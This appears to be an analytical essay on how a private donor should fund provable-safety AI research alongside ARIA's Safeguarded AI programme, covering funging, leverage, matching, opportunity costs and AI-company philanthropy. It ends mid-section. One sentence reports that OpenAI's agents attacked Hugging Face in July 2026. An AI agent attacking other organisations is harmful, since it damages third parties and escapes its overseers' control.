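In 2023 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) announced Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a $20m programme with Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Its subject was close to provable safety. The NSF acknowledged that proving a learning system safe for every possible input might be impossible, and asked for guarantees under realistic but suitably pessimistic conditions. This resembles the guarantee relative to a world model that Dalrymple and colleagues describe, although the NSF also accepted evidence from testing. The first awards totalled $10.9m for 11 projects.

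Public money may have attracted philanthropic money to this programme, or the influence may have run the other way. If the NSF would have funded little work on the subject without its philanthropic partners, then they crowded in the public money. If the NSF was going to run the programme anyway, they may only have made it larger. The NSF and its partners announced the programme together, so the timing doesn't show which is true. The NSF clearly supplied a review system that university scientists already knew and trusted, which a foundation would find expensive to build. As with OpenAI and AISI, sharing that system made it easier to spend private money on academic research.

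HACMS, the DARPA programme that ARIA cites as its precedent, used public money to show that proofs about software could matter in practice. The researchers behind seL4 had already shown that a microkernel could be verified when they published their proof in 2009. HACMS began in 2012, put verified components into existing vehicles and had professional attackers try to compromise them. In one kind of test, the attackers started with control of one part of a vehicle's software and tried to break into the rest. The programme gave funders who had doubted the practical value of such proofs good reason to change their minds.

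It is harder to show that she then spent more. Ammann cites HACMS to argue that ARIA's cybersecurity work is possible in principle, so the clearest example of later funding is another government programme, more than a decade later. This is weak evidence that HACMS led to the funding, because ARIA's reading list also includes the original seL4 paper and an account of a verified compiler from the same year, and Ammann could have argued from those. HACMS may also have influenced companies and philanthropists, but there seems to be no estimate of what they spent as a result.

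The cost of proof for large systems may explain why more money did not follow quickly. Even a funder convinced by the demonstration could reasonably decide that she couldn't afford to repeat it. ARIA's cybersecurity teams are therefore more likely to attract other money if they publish the hours and computing costs behind each verified component, along with the results of the attacks. A foundation could use those figures to estimate the cost of the next component, including the proofs engineers would have to redo each time the software changes.

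## How governments and other donors respond to philanthropic money

Philanthropists can also change what public bodies and other donors spend. If the donor gives £1m to a verification team, ARIA might reject the team because it no longer needs public money, or accept it because somebody else has examined it closely. GiveWell calls the first response *funging*, from "fungible". It happens when a gift pays for something another funder would have paid for, so its real effect is to free that funder's money. GiveWell calls the second response *leverage*, which happens when a gift causes another funder to spend more on the area than it otherwise would have.

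Earmarking a gift does not prevent funging. In an example from GiveWell (2021), it has $15m to allocate. Vitamin A supplements are the best use and need $5m, and malaria nets come next and need $20m. If a donor gives $50 to the vitamin programme, GiveWell gives that programme $50 less and puts the money into nets, so the donor has in effect funded nets.

### What a gift is worth after others react

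Let f be the probability that another funder would have made the same gift. Let u be the value of what that funder does with its freed money, as a fraction of the value of the gift. With probability 1 − f, nobody would have replaced the donor and her gift keeps its full value. With probability f, it only frees money worth u. The expected value of the gift, as a share of its face value, is therefore

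(1 − f) + f × u = 1 − f(1 − u)

If f is 0.4 and u is 0.1, the result is 1 − 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.64, so the donor's £10m does as much good as £6.4m that no other funder would have provided.

GiveWell's *The fungibility question* (2024) contains real estimates for a programme that gives children preventive malaria medicine. GiveWell estimated a 20% chance that one of the two largest malaria funders would pay for the programme in Sokoto State, Nigeria, if GiveWell did not, and a 65% chance in Togo. It valued other uses of such a funder's money at about 14% of the programme's value. The formula gives 0.83 for Sokoto and 0.44 for Togo. GiveWell rated the programme about 2.7 times as cost-effective in Sokoto as in Togo, and funging alone would account for a factor of 1.9.

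Asked by a reader where such probabilities came from, a staff member called them "necessarily subjective guesses". GiveWell has occasionally checked them by finding out whether programmes it declined to fund went ahead anyway. The donor could do the same with provable safety proposals that ARIA or Coefficient Giving has rejected since 2024. The teams that bid for ARIA's cancelled £18m award would be a good place to start, because they all lost the same funding opportunity at the same time.

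The value of u depends on what the donor cares about. If Coefficient Giving would otherwise have paid for the team she funds, it would probably spend the freed money on other AI safety work. A donor who wants safer AI by any route might set u at 0.8, so with f at 0.4 her gift would keep 92% of its value. If she specifically wants mathematical guarantees, she might set u at 0.1, and her gift would keep 64%.

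Leverage adds a term. Let m be the extra money that each pound of the gift brings in from other funders, and w the value of what that money would otherwise have done, measured in the same way as u:

1 − f(1 − u) + m(1 − w)

If the donor's gift brings in 30p per pound, and that money would have done half as much good elsewhere (w = 0.5), the extra term is 0.3 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.15, and the total rises from 0.64 to 0.79. If w is 1, leverage adds nothing. If w is above 1, the gift does harm by drawing money away from something better. A donor who persuades the AI Security Institute to spend more on formal verification therefore needs to know what the Institute would cut.

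GiveWell's *Revisiting leverage* (2018) gives an example in which a charity spends $5,000 on magic pills, which causes the government to spend $5,000 on distributing them. Together they save 1,000 lives, but the government would otherwise have saved 250 lives with its money. A fundraiser who ignored the government's costs would claim to save a life for every $5. GiveWell's 2011 method added up everyone's costs, which gives $10 per life. Its later method subtracts the 250 lives and divides the charity's $5,000 by the remaining 750, which gives about $6.67. In the formula, m is 1 and w is 0.5, so the charity's money does 1.5 times as much good as it would without leverage.

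GiveWell applied the method to its recommended charities in 2017. Compared with counting all costs equally, it lowered the estimated cost-effectiveness of the Against Malaria Foundation by a fifth, because other funders might have bought some of the nets. It doubled the estimate for the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative, a deworming charity, because governments and drug companies covered about 60% of the costs and would mostly have used those resources less well.

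GiveWell acknowledged that its model covered only the short term. The model left out the possibility that governments take something over years after philanthropists show that it works, which GiveWell considered separately, by judgement. Such takeovers could be the largest form of leverage for provable safety. A donor who ignores them will undervalue demonstrations, though a hopeful guess about them can justify almost any grant.

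### The hidden zero

In *The hidden zero problem*, Budolfson and Spears (2019) write the good done by a donated dollar as a product of three factors:

good done per unit of activity × activity per dollar of budget × change in budget per dollar donated

A donation to a charity that is excellent on the other factors still does no good if the last factor is zero. For example, suppose a billionaire tops up a proof laboratory's budget to exactly £5m a year. If another donor gives £1m, the billionaire gives £4m instead of £5m, and the laboratory's budget stays the same. Budolfson and Spears add that a donation could even do harm.

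The arithmetic is right, but the last factor is exactly zero only if the richer backer is willing to fill any gap, knows about it, and can pay before the opportunity has gone. Each condition can fail. Coefficient Giving says it sometimes finds outstanding opportunities in AI safety that Good Ventures, its largest funding partner, chooses not to support. It also says it was slow to act on the view that progress in AI had raised the value of technical safety work, and was glad the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund was already funding some. A backer can also become unable or unwilling to pay. According to GiveWell, the US government froze foreign aid payments and terminated projects in early 2025, and only some of them later resumed.

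If each condition holds with a probability of 80%, independently of the others, f is about 0.51. With u at 0.1, the gift keeps 54% of its value. Even if f is 1 and the proof laboratory gains nothing from the donor's £1m, the gift is still worth u, because the billionaire has another £1m to spend elsewhere. A gift loses all its value to funging only if the other funder's freed money does no good.

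The donor should still take the argument seriously, because Coefficient Giving has funded provable safety. It supported Theorem, a research nonprofit that became a startup, to develop formal verification for AI-written code. If a similar team has already spoken to Coefficient Giving, f could be high, but it is probably much lower for a small group of mathematicians that no foundation has assessed.

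The first factor can also be zero. *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism* (2023) criticises the assumption that a charity's benefits rise continuously with its scale. For example, if a library of verified components is useless until it is finished, a gift that pays for part of it may achieve nothing unless other funders pay for the rest.

### Waiting for the other funder

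If one funder fills every gap, other funders have a reason to wait. Suppose a donor and a foundation are each willing to pay the full £2m that a verification team needs. If either learns that the other will pay, it can spend its own money on something else, so each gains by hiding its plans and waiting. GiveWell's *Donor coordination and the “giver’s dilemma”* proposes that funders in this position tell each other the truth and each pay half.

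GiveWell faced a version of this problem in 2014. A donor told it privately that they would give $1m to the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative, which GiveWell thought should raise $6.3m in total. If GiveWell had subtracted the whole gift from the amount it recommended others give, the total would have stayed at $6.3m. If the donor had kept quiet, the total would have been $7.3m. GiveWell set its target at $6.8m, so the donor's openness halved the gift's effect. GiveWell thought that cancelling the whole effect would have given the donor a reason to keep quiet next time.

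Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, dealt with the problem on a larger scale in GiveWell's *Good Ventures and giving now vs. later* (2015). Good Ventures could have given GiveWell's recommended charities anything from nothing to more than $100m that year, and GiveWell expected individuals to give tens of millions. If Good Ventures had paid for everything at the start, GiveWell would have stopped recommending the charities to individuals and lost their money. Karnofsky compared the other policies open to it:

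| Large funder's policy | Effect of an outside dollar on the charity's total | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Wait, then fill whatever gap remains | None | Outside donors have no reason to give |
| Match each outside dollar | $2 | Outside donors decide how much the large funder gives, and to whom |
| Split: pay a fixed share of the gap | $1 | Part of the gap may stay open |

GiveWell chose splitting, recommending that Good Ventures cover all of the most important gaps ($24.9m) and half of the wider set of good opportunities, for a total of about $44.4m. Good Ventures dropped this approach in 2016 and instead gave according to its own overall budget.

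The economist S. Nageeb Ali thought splitting was defensible, according to GiveWell's *A conversation with Professor S. Nageeb Ali, May 9, 2016* (2016). The large funder moves first, so everyone else can see how much is left to raise. He expected donors to discover within a few years if their gifts made no difference, as players in economic experiments gradually do. He also discussed a compromise in which the large funder pays half, waits, and then fills half of what remains. If the gap were £10m and others gave £2m, the large funder would pay £5m and then £1.5m, bringing the total raised to £8.5m. Each pound from others would add 50p to that total.

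Carl Shulman, on his blog Reflective Disequilibrium (2016), found a flaw in the claim that an outside dollar adds a full dollar under splitting. Any part of the gap left open returns the next year, and the large funder then pays half of it. A donor who closes $100 of the gap today therefore saves the large funder $50 next year, $25 the year after and $12.50 the year after that. After three years she has added only $12.50. She adds more if some opportunities expire before the large funder reaches them. If a share d of them expires each year, her gift keeps 2d/(1 + d) of its value, which is 18% when d is 10% and 67% when d is 50%.

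Some opportunities in provable safety expire quickly, such as the chance to keep a team together after its members have received offers from AI companies. A donor can expect little funging on those. But a survey of existing proof tools will be about as useful next year, so a large funder who likes the idea will probably pay for it eventually. Early money can also help an organisation grow, which enlarges its funding gap the next year and weakens Shulman's effect.

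In *GiveWell and the problem of partial funding*, Benjamin Hoffman objects that splitting asks donors to be guarded and to give no more than their fair share, whereas doing good ordinarily means doing what seems best and speaking freely about it. His objection is strongest where funders can negotiate directly. Karnofsky meant splitting for cases where they cannot, such as when the other funders are a crowd of individual donors. Provable safety has perhaps five important funders, who could agree on shares in a few phone calls.

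A funder may also wait because she expects to find better uses for the money later. Karnofsky (2016), in *Good Ventures and Giving Now vs. Later (2016 Update)*, compared a gift today with the "last dollar", meaning the last money Good Ventures would give. He imagined four independent possibilities, each with a 10% chance of making the last dollar five times as good as a gift to GiveWell's charities. The chance that at least one comes true is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%. Saving the money would therefore be 0.34 × 5 = 1.7 times as good on average, even if it were worthless otherwise.

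Karnofsky called his view unstable, and the 10% figures were only illustrative. However, one of the four possibilities was that a cause such as AI risk would be able to absorb far more money, and Coefficient Giving's AI budget for 2026 suggests that this has happened. He also thought he had spent too much of 2016 on coordination between donors and too little on the value of the last dollar. The donor with £10m could make the same mistake by spending months guessing what ARIA will do without deciding what she would do with the money in 2028.

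### Grantees that limit one funder's share

Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) reports that many of its top grantees want only a minority of their funding to come from any one source, such as Good Ventures. A dollar from another donor can therefore lead Good Ventures to give about one more. Coefficient Giving has also occasionally offered formal one-to-one matches.

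If an organisation accepts at most a share s of its budget from one funder, each outside dollar allows that funder to add up to s/(1 − s) dollars. That is $1 for a limit of one half, 50 cents for a third, and 25 cents for a fifth. GiveWell, for example, allows Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures to cover at most 20% of its operating expenses (GiveWell, 2017). An outside dollar has this effect only if the large funder has already reached the limit and wants to give more, and the organisation can use the money from both sources.

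Coefficient Giving also claims that it can typically offer outside donors opportunities 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants. Suppose a capped organisation does p times as much good per dollar as one of those marginal grants. An outside dollar brings in a second dollar from Good Ventures, which would otherwise have gone to a marginal grant, so the gain is 2p − 1 times the good done by a marginal dollar. For that to be between 2 and 5, p has to be between 1.5 and 3. That is believable, because the cap stops Good Ventures from funding the organisation until it is no better than the marginal grants. Without a match, p would have to be between 2 and 5. The claim may already include the match, so doubling the 2 to 5 figure could count the match twice.

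Coefficient Giving made this claim while soliciting donors who would give at least $250,000 a year, and it shows no calculation to support it. The claim also dates from October 2025, before Coefficient Giving's AI safety budget grew to over $1bn a year. If that growth has lowered the value of Good Ventures' marginal grants, other donors' best opportunities may now be better than those grants by a wider margin. But the larger budget, or new donors, may have filled the gaps that Coefficient Giving had in mind.

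The case for varied funders is also weaker in provable safety than in the policy work that Coefficient Giving emphasises. A think tank that advises European governments has good reason to want European money, but who funded a proof does not affect whether a proof checker accepts it. Independence would matter more for an organisation that maintains proof tools or writes specifications, because companies and regulators that rely on it would not want one funder to control it.

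### Who will maintain ARIA's tools after 2027?

ARIA's programme ends at the end of 2027. In May 2026, Ammann listed the maintenance, documentation, standards, governance and contributor community for its tools as still to be worked out. The tools are open-source or permissively licensed by default, so anyone could take them over, though no one is required to.

Suppose, with invented figures, that upkeep of the toolkit costs £2m a year for five years, which the donor's £10m would cover. Continuous upkeep is worth 100 units. Upkeep is worth 70 if the money arrives late and some of the engineers have left, and an abandoned toolkit is worth nothing. Without the donor, there is a 40% chance that a public body pays the full £10m on time. Any public money her gift frees up does a tenth as much good elsewhere.

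If she commits the full £10m now, officials have no funding gap to fill, and the chance of renewed public money for upkeep falls to roughly zero. The toolkit is certain to survive, but it had a 40% chance of surviving anyway, so she adds 60 units by securing it. The public money she frees adds another 4, for a total of 64, the same as in the earlier calculation.

She could instead offer £5m on condition that a public body adds £5m by a fixed date in 2027. This halves the price for officials and might raise the chance of public money from 40% to 60%, but the expected amount falls from £4m (40% of £10m) to £3m (60% of £5m). She might not have to offer so much, since ARIA's cancelled machine-learning award required only £3.6m of outside money alongside ARIA's £18m. On the same terms, she would offer about £1.7m of the £10m.

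If the donor waits and nobody knows she is interested, the chance of public money stays at 40%, and she funds the work late if the government does not fund it. If officials know she will step in, they have less reason to find the money, and the chance might fall to 20%. A matching offer has the same weakness when officials do not believe she would withhold her money if they contributed nothing.

She could also offer a guarantee, promising to pay in full and on time if no public body does. When the United States cut aid in 2025, GiveWell gave guarantees for malaria campaigns and believes they helped the campaigns go ahead until US funding returned. A guarantee lets engineers plan, so the toolkit keeps its full value. Officials would know about the guarantee, so the table uses the same 20% chance of public money.

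| Donor's choice | Chance of public money | Her expected spending on upkeep | Units added | Units added if she spends the rest at 5 per £1m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit £10m now | 0% | £10m | 64 | 64 |
| Match £5m | 60% | £3m | 21 | 56 |
| Wait, plans unknown | 40% | £6m | 42 | 62 |
| Wait, plans known | 20% | £8m | 38 | 48 |
| Guarantee | 20% | £8m | 62 | 72 |

The guarantee does best on these figures because the toolkit always survives and the public still sometimes pays. However, it ties up £10m until officials decide, and it would be no better than committing now if it ended their interest in paying. The value of the match depends on how officials respond. If it raised the chance of public money only from 40% to 45%, it would add about 3 units for each £1m the donor spent on upkeep, and she would do better to spend that money elsewhere. If the chance of public money without her were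 10%, committing now would add 91 units, more than she could achieve by spending the money elsewhere at 5 units per £1m. She should therefore ask ARIA and other public bodies how likely they are to pay before she chooses.

A shorter commitment might make later public funding more likely. If she paid £4m for the first two years, officials deciding whether to fund the remaining three would see working tools, with users who would complain if the tools disappeared. GiveWell leaves this kind of government take-up out of its model. But officials might also conclude that philanthropists will pay, so she would need to announce an end date and keep to it.

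Waiting until late 2027 would also let the donor see whether teams without ARIA money use the tools, an advantage the table leaves out. If they do not, upkeep may not be worth £10m from anyone. She can keep most of this advantage without waiting by offering a match or a guarantee that applies only if an agreed number of outside teams are using the tools by a given date.

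## What each kind of money would otherwise buy

The comparison of ways to maintain ARIA's toolkit assumed that the donor could get 5 units of good per £1m by spending elsewhere. If she could get 8, committing the whole £10m at once would be a mistake. The *opportunity cost* of money is the value of the best other use of it. A grant can be fully additional and still do less good than its opportunity cost. Even if a team would certainly break up without her £2m, the donor should turn that team down if another would do more with the money.

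ARIA, a foundation and the taxpayer could all pay for the same verification team, and each would give up something different.

### The price of a tax pound

When the government raises one more pound in tax, the public usually loses more than a pound, because people change their behaviour to pay less tax, for example by working fewer hours. Economists call the total loss the *marginal cost of public funds*. Ballard, Shoven and Whalley (1985) estimated the extra loss per dollar of US tax at 17 to 56 cents, depending on the tax and how strongly people respond to it. New Zealand's Treasury tells officials to add 20% for this loss. At that rate, Safeguarded AI's £59m costs the public about £71m.

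British officials do not normally add such a charge. Instead, they look for projects whose benefits comfortably exceed their costs. The Department for Transport, for example, calls a scheme "high" value for money only if it returns at least £2 of benefit for each £1 of public money.

The marginal cost of public funds is the right measure for a minister deciding whether to raise taxes to pay for research, but ARIA works within a budget that the government has already set. Without Safeguarded AI, ARIA would probably have spent most of the £59m on other research, so the programme's opportunity cost is the value of that research. That value can exceed the amount spent by much more than 20%. The Department of Health and Social Care has assumed that the National Health Service can buy an extra year of healthy life for about £15,000, while the Treasury values such a year at about £70,000. On those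 figures, patients lose about £4.70 of benefit for every £1 taken from the health budget.

In *Dominic Cummings’ "moonshot" agency awarded £52m to US tech firms*, Amin and Wichers mention other ARIA awards for a wearable device to treat mental illness, for energy-efficient AI and for courses that teach scientists to start companies, as well as an experiment in blocking sunlight to cool the earth. Little of this would make AI safer. Energy-efficient AI might even make it less safe, if cheaper computing speeds up AI before safety research is ready. A philanthropic safety fund that declined the same team would normally give the money to another safety project.

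To illustrate the effect with invented numbers, suppose that leaving £1m with ordinary households does one unit of good and that a £5m grant to a verification team does 30 units, all from safer AI.

| Who pays the £5m | What the money would otherwise do | Safety units given up | Other units given up | Net gain, counting safety only | Net gain, counting everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARIA | Fund another ARIA programme | 2 | 22 | 28 | 6 |
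| A safety foundation | Fund another AI safety project | 26 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Households, through a new tax | Stay with households (at a 20% charge) | 0 | 6 | 30 | 24 |

For someone who counts only AI safety, the grant displaces little of value when ARIA pays and much when the foundation pays. If the foundation's next project were worth 31 units, its grant to the verification team would do net harm, while ARIA's would still do good. The difference is much smaller for someone who values treatments for mental illness as highly as safer AI, since the gain is 6 units from one funder and 4 from the other. How little ARIA's grant displaces therefore depends partly on whose values one uses, and a British taxpayer has no reason to ignore the 22 units that ARIA's money would otherwise produce.

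The figures also depend on who inside ARIA is deciding. A programme director with a fixed budget gives up other provable safety work when she makes a grant. When ARIA stopped the machine-learning competition, for example, the £18m stayed within Safeguarded AI and went to tooling. Only a decision about the programme's size trades provable safety work against neuroscience or climate research. The same distinction affects funging. If the donor pays for a team that ARIA would have funded, the freed money may stay in provable safety until the end of 2027 and keep most of its value to the donor. After that, it would probably go to other fields.

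### What ARIA owes the United Kingdom

The Act of Parliament that created ARIA requires it only to have regard to the desirability of benefiting the UK through economic growth, scientific innovation or a better quality of life. Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the House of Commons science and technology committee, put it more strongly, telling Amin and Wichers that ARIA must benefit the UK in these ways. Even under the Act's softer wording, ARIA would struggle to justify a grant whose benefits all went abroad.

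In 2026 Democracy for Sale, a British investigative newsletter, and the *Guardian* questioned whether ARIA was meeting this duty. Amin and Wichers found that £52m of the £400m ARIA had allocated in two years went to twelve American firms, nine based in the United States and three that had set up British arms shortly before winning their awards. A day after incorporating a British subsidiary, Pillar VC, a venture capital firm, received £10.9m to run fellowships for AI researchers. Rain Neuromorphics, a chip company whose backers include Sam Altman, received almost £9m, and it is unclear whether the company is still trading.

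ARIA replied that "over 80% of our funding goes to UK-based teams", and that it funds foreign organisations to bring scientific capabilities to Britain, under contracts that protect the benefits. Some of the firms supported this. Normal Computing said ARIA had made a British presence a condition of its award, and that it had since spent about one and a half times the award's value in the UK. Motif Neurotech said more than half of its money paid for work by a British start-up.

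The two sets of figures are compatible. The £52m is 13% of £400m, so up to 7% could have gone to teams in other countries, and ARIA may count the three new British arms as UK-based. But a team's location is weak evidence about who benefits, because a British team can sell its invention to an American company and an American team can train British engineers. ARIA does not usually take shares or intellectual property in the companies it funds. It reportedly charges a royalty on inventions that companies commercialise abroad, although Amin and Wichers could not establish how this works.

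Safeguarded AI's toolkit is unusual in that anyone in the world will be able to use it for free. Britain will capture only part of the benefit, mainly through the people the programme trains and the safer software the country uses. A donor who cares about AI safety everywhere also counts the benefits abroad in full, so the programme is worth more to her than to a minister who counts only British gains. This difference also affects new grants. If the best team for a particular proof is in California, a foundation can pay it. ARIA has shown that it can too, but it has to argue that the grant will benefit Britain and may now expect to defend that argument in public.

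### Tax relief and Reich's defence of foundations

Philanthropic money is partly public. A British donor who pays the top 45% rate of income tax can get £10m to a UK charity for £5.5m of her own money. She gives £8m, the charity reclaims £2m in basic-rate tax through a scheme called Gift Aid, and she claims back £2.5m, provided she has paid enough tax. The Treasury therefore pays the other £4.5m, and the opportunity cost of that part is whatever the government would have done with it.

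Tax relief makes giving cheaper for a donor than spending on herself, but it does not make provable safety cheaper than other charitable causes, since she would get the same relief for a gift to a hospital. It also favours British charities, so a donor who wants to support a team in California has to give through a UK charity that can fund work abroad, or lose the relief.

Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford University, asks in *Just Giving* (2018) why a democracy should subsidise foundations at all. They let rich people turn private wealth into public influence, with the taxpayer's help, and neither voters nor customers can remove them. His defence of foundations starts from the same lack of accountability:

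1. Some experiments in social policy are valuable but risky, and take longer to pay off than an electoral term.
2. Politicians avoid them because voters punish visible failures, and companies avoid them because they earn no profit.
3. Foundations fear neither voters nor customers, so they can run these experiments.
4. If an experiment succeeds, the government can take it over, and voters can then decide whether to keep it.

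Reich concludes that the subsidy is justified as a way to pay for discovery. Much early work on AI safety fits this account, since foundations paid for it years before governments took an interest.

The existence of ARIA is a good objection to the second step. Its founding Act lets it give particular weight to ambitious research with a high risk of failure, and prevents ministers from dissolving it in its first ten years. Parliament gave a public body much of the freedom that Reich attributes to foundations. If governments can build such bodies, the case for subsidising private ones is weaker. In provable safety the usual order has been partly reversed, since a public programme is running the experiment and a donor is considering whether to take over the toolkit.

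Reich could answer that ARIA is an exception, and that the criticism of its American awards is the kind of pressure that makes officials cautious. That answer has some force, but ARIA funded the programme anyway. Public and philanthropic funding are better compared project by project, because a foundation that pays for something ARIA would have funded is not adding an experiment, and its tax relief has bought little discovery.

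Unlike ARIA, philanthropists can pay for criticism of the government that funds ARIA, or of companies ARIA hopes to attract. Coefficient Giving supports Redwood Research, which OpenAI brought in to help investigate how its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. Philanthropists can also act quickly. Coefficient Giving approved its $10m for Jacob Tsimerman's institute 12 days after first speaking to him, and a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the investigator. This speed advantage is smaller over ARIA than over most public funders, because ARIA has little red tape and reviews its cybersecurity applications every quarter.

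Concentration of funding is a more serious weakness in Reich's account. Experiments are most informative when many funders try different things, but in AI safety one funder is far larger than the rest. Sarah Wolfolds, who studies nonprofits at Cornell University, warns in The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude* that nonprofits tend to move their programmes towards the available money, which can leave other causes neglected. A verification group whose main prospective funder prefers another approach may change its research rather than look for another funder.

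The money is also closely tied to the companies under study. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on what those companies are worth. Dustin Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. A spokesperson told *The New York Times* that he and Cari Tuna moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally. The stake's value still depends on Anthropic's success.

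### Pledges and payments

New wealth from AI companies could change the opportunity cost of a philanthropic grant more than anything ARIA does. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 at a record valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. Its seven founders have said they will give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price.

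A month earlier, Anthropic committed 5% of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholder approval (*Investing in the public benefit*, 2026). The board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by half above a set baseline. At the listing valuation, 5% is worth $75bn. Anthropic also matches its employees' gifts of shares. Together, the three commitments cover about a fifth of the company, or roughly $300bn.

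Hardly any of this money is available to a provable safety team today. Canelakes (2026) points out in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that the founders can withdraw their pledge and that all the sums rise and fall with the share price. According to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027. Anthropic will own its fund through a limited liability company with no charitable status. American private foundations generally have to file public tax returns and distribute about 5% of their assets each year, which for $75bn would be $3.75bn. The fund will have neither duty, though Anthropic has promised to report on what it does.

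The fund may also have little to do with AI safety. Anthropic's main example of how the fund might be used is helping workers whose jobs AI disrupts. The company says it keeps its safety research in-house because the research has commercial value as well as public benefit. Its founders and employees may be more likely to fund provable safety, since many of them have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money where it does the most good. Global health and animal charities are also seeking donations from them.

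The OpenAI Foundation has a longer record, and its payments have lagged far behind its wealth. Its 26% stake in OpenAI was worth about $130bn, and it has pledged $25bn to health and "AI resilience". The foundation paid out about $7.6m in 2024, the Observer reported, including $950,000 to the University of California, Berkeley, for research on controlling very capable AI. In 2025 it gave $40.5m to 208 community nonprofits. It plans to spend at least $1bn in 2026, more than a hundred times what it paid out in 2024, but at $1bn a year the pledge would still take 25 years to pay.

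| Source of money | Amount announced or projected | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's founders | $112bn at the listing price | Voluntary and revocable pledge |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | 5% of shares, about $75bn at the listing price | Method and pace of giving unclear |
| OpenAI Foundation | $25bn, including at least $1bn in 2026 | About $7.6m paid out in 2024 |
| Coefficient Giving, AI safety | Over $1bn in 2026 | Grant commitments, some spread over two or three years |
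| American AI wealth as a whole | $37bn to $40bn a year | Projections |

The projections in the last row come from Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe, who estimated at least $37bn of intended giving a year, and Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, who expects about $40bn. Berger's figure assumed that both Anthropic and OpenAI would go public. Neither estimate is a promise, but even 0.1% of $40bn would give provable safety $40m a year, compared with about $23m from ARIA.

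Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* quotes Phil Buchanan, who runs the Center for Effective Philanthropy, saying he would not get too excited until he saw evidence of what was happening. Donors should be similarly cautious, lowering their estimates of other funders' opportunity costs when grants go out and giving pledges some weight only in decisions about later years.

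### More money and a lower bar

Suppose a foundation can choose among five safety projects that cost $100m each. They are worth 10, 8, 7, 6 and 4 units per $1m, and the one worth 6 is in provable safety. With $300m, the foundation pays for the best three. Adding provable safety would mean dropping the project worth 7 and losing 1 unit per $1m. With $500m, the foundation can pay for all five. If it had to find money for provable safety, it would drop the project worth 4 and gain 2 units per $1m. The provable safety project is still worth 6, but its opportunity cost has fallen from 7 to 4 units per $1m.

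Coefficient Giving's commitments to AI safety have nearly tripled since 2025. If value grew with the logarithm of spending, as in the earlier model, an extra dollar from it would now do about 35% as much good as it did then. The actual drop is probably smaller because the available projects have also changed. Coefficient Giving has asked its best grantees for larger plans and is helping to found new organisations. It also thinks transformative AI may arrive sooner than it once expected, which makes some safety work more valuable. Coefficient Giving has not said how much its funding bar for AI safety has changed.

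The opportunity cost of newly rich donors' money varies more. If an Anthropic employee funds provable safety instead of malaria nets, AI safety as a whole gains the full amount, just as it does when ARIA pays. But the malaria charity loses that money, and many donors would consider this a greater loss than whatever ARIA would otherwise have funded. If the employee would otherwise have kept the shares for ten years, the loss is the good those shares could have done in 2036.

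### Hours as a second budget

Because staff time is Coefficient Giving's main limit, it has in effect two budgets, one of dollars and one of hours, and each grant uses some of both:

opportunity cost = money × value of money + hours × value of an hour

More money lowers the value of each £1m but raises the value of each hour of a grantmaker's time, since that hour can now release more funding. In an invented example, £1m might be worth 5 units before the increase and 3 after it, while an hour might be worth 0.1 units before and 0.15 after.

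| Grant | Hours to assess | Opportunity cost before | Opportunity cost after |
|---|---|---|---|
| £1m to a small group of proof theorists | 80 | 5 + 8 = 13 | 3 + 12 = 15 |
| £50m to a large organisation | 200 | 250 + 20 = 270 | 150 + 30 = 180 |

The large grant has become a third cheaper for the foundation, while the small one has become slightly more expensive. This would help explain why most of the grants over $20m that Coefficient Giving has ever made against global catastrophic risks date from 2026. It would also put provable safety at a disadvantage, because many of its teams are small and a generalist needs longer to judge a proposal in category theory than one for another round of testing.

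To reduce the staff time each grant takes, Coefficient Giving has shortened its investigations and removed steps from its approval process. It has also begun hiring aggressively. However, a grantmaker who spends 40 hours on a proposal will miss some problems that she would have found in 80. A foundation can also save time by giving a block of money to a smaller fund with specialist staff, so that it makes one decision instead of many small ones.

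### Now or in two years

Coefficient Giving prefers money now to money in two years. It expects a wave of new donors, and it is paying for growth so that there will be strong organisations for them to support. For example, a hypothetical team of five that doubles its staff every year will have 20 people in two years and can then use a large grant well. If nobody pays for the first doubling, the team will still have five people when a funder arrives in 2028 with £10m, and it will be unable to spend the money.

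A falling bar is also a reason to give sooner. If £1m buys 5 units today and will buy 3 in two years, waiting makes sense only if the money grows by at least 67% over those two years, or about 29% a year. Ordinary investments rarely grow that fast. Shares in AI companies sometimes have, and Anthropic's valuation rose from close to $1 trillion earlier in 2026 to $1.5 trillion when it listed. A donor who holds such shares might think she should keep them and give later.

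However, the shares would be worth most when safety projects needed her money least. Suppose there is an even chance that her shares double or halve over two years. If they double, other AI donors are richer too, and the bar falls to 2.5 units per £1m. If they halve, those donors withdraw, and the bar rises to 7. For each £1m of shares that she holds now, she can expect:

½ × (2 × 2.5) + ½ × (0.5 × 7) = 4.25 units

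That is less than the 5 units she could have today, even though she would have 25% more money on average. A donor who keeps £1m in cash expects ½ × 2.5 + ½ × 7 = 4.75 units. Her money doesn't grow, but in this example it does more good than the shareholder's because she still has the full £1m to give in the bad case, when it buys the most.

Public money has a similar advantage, because ARIA's budget does not depend on Anthropic's share price. If AI shares fell sharply in 2027, British grants already under contract would continue while some philanthropic plans shrank. But that protection would last only until December 2027, when Safeguarded AI ends.

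## Leave the field, fill its gaps or add to it

Now that ARIA funds provable safety, the donor with £10m can give to other work, fund provable safety projects that public money does not, or add to the kinds of project it already supports. She can check the premises of the argument for each choice.

### Leaving

The case for giving elsewhere has four premises:

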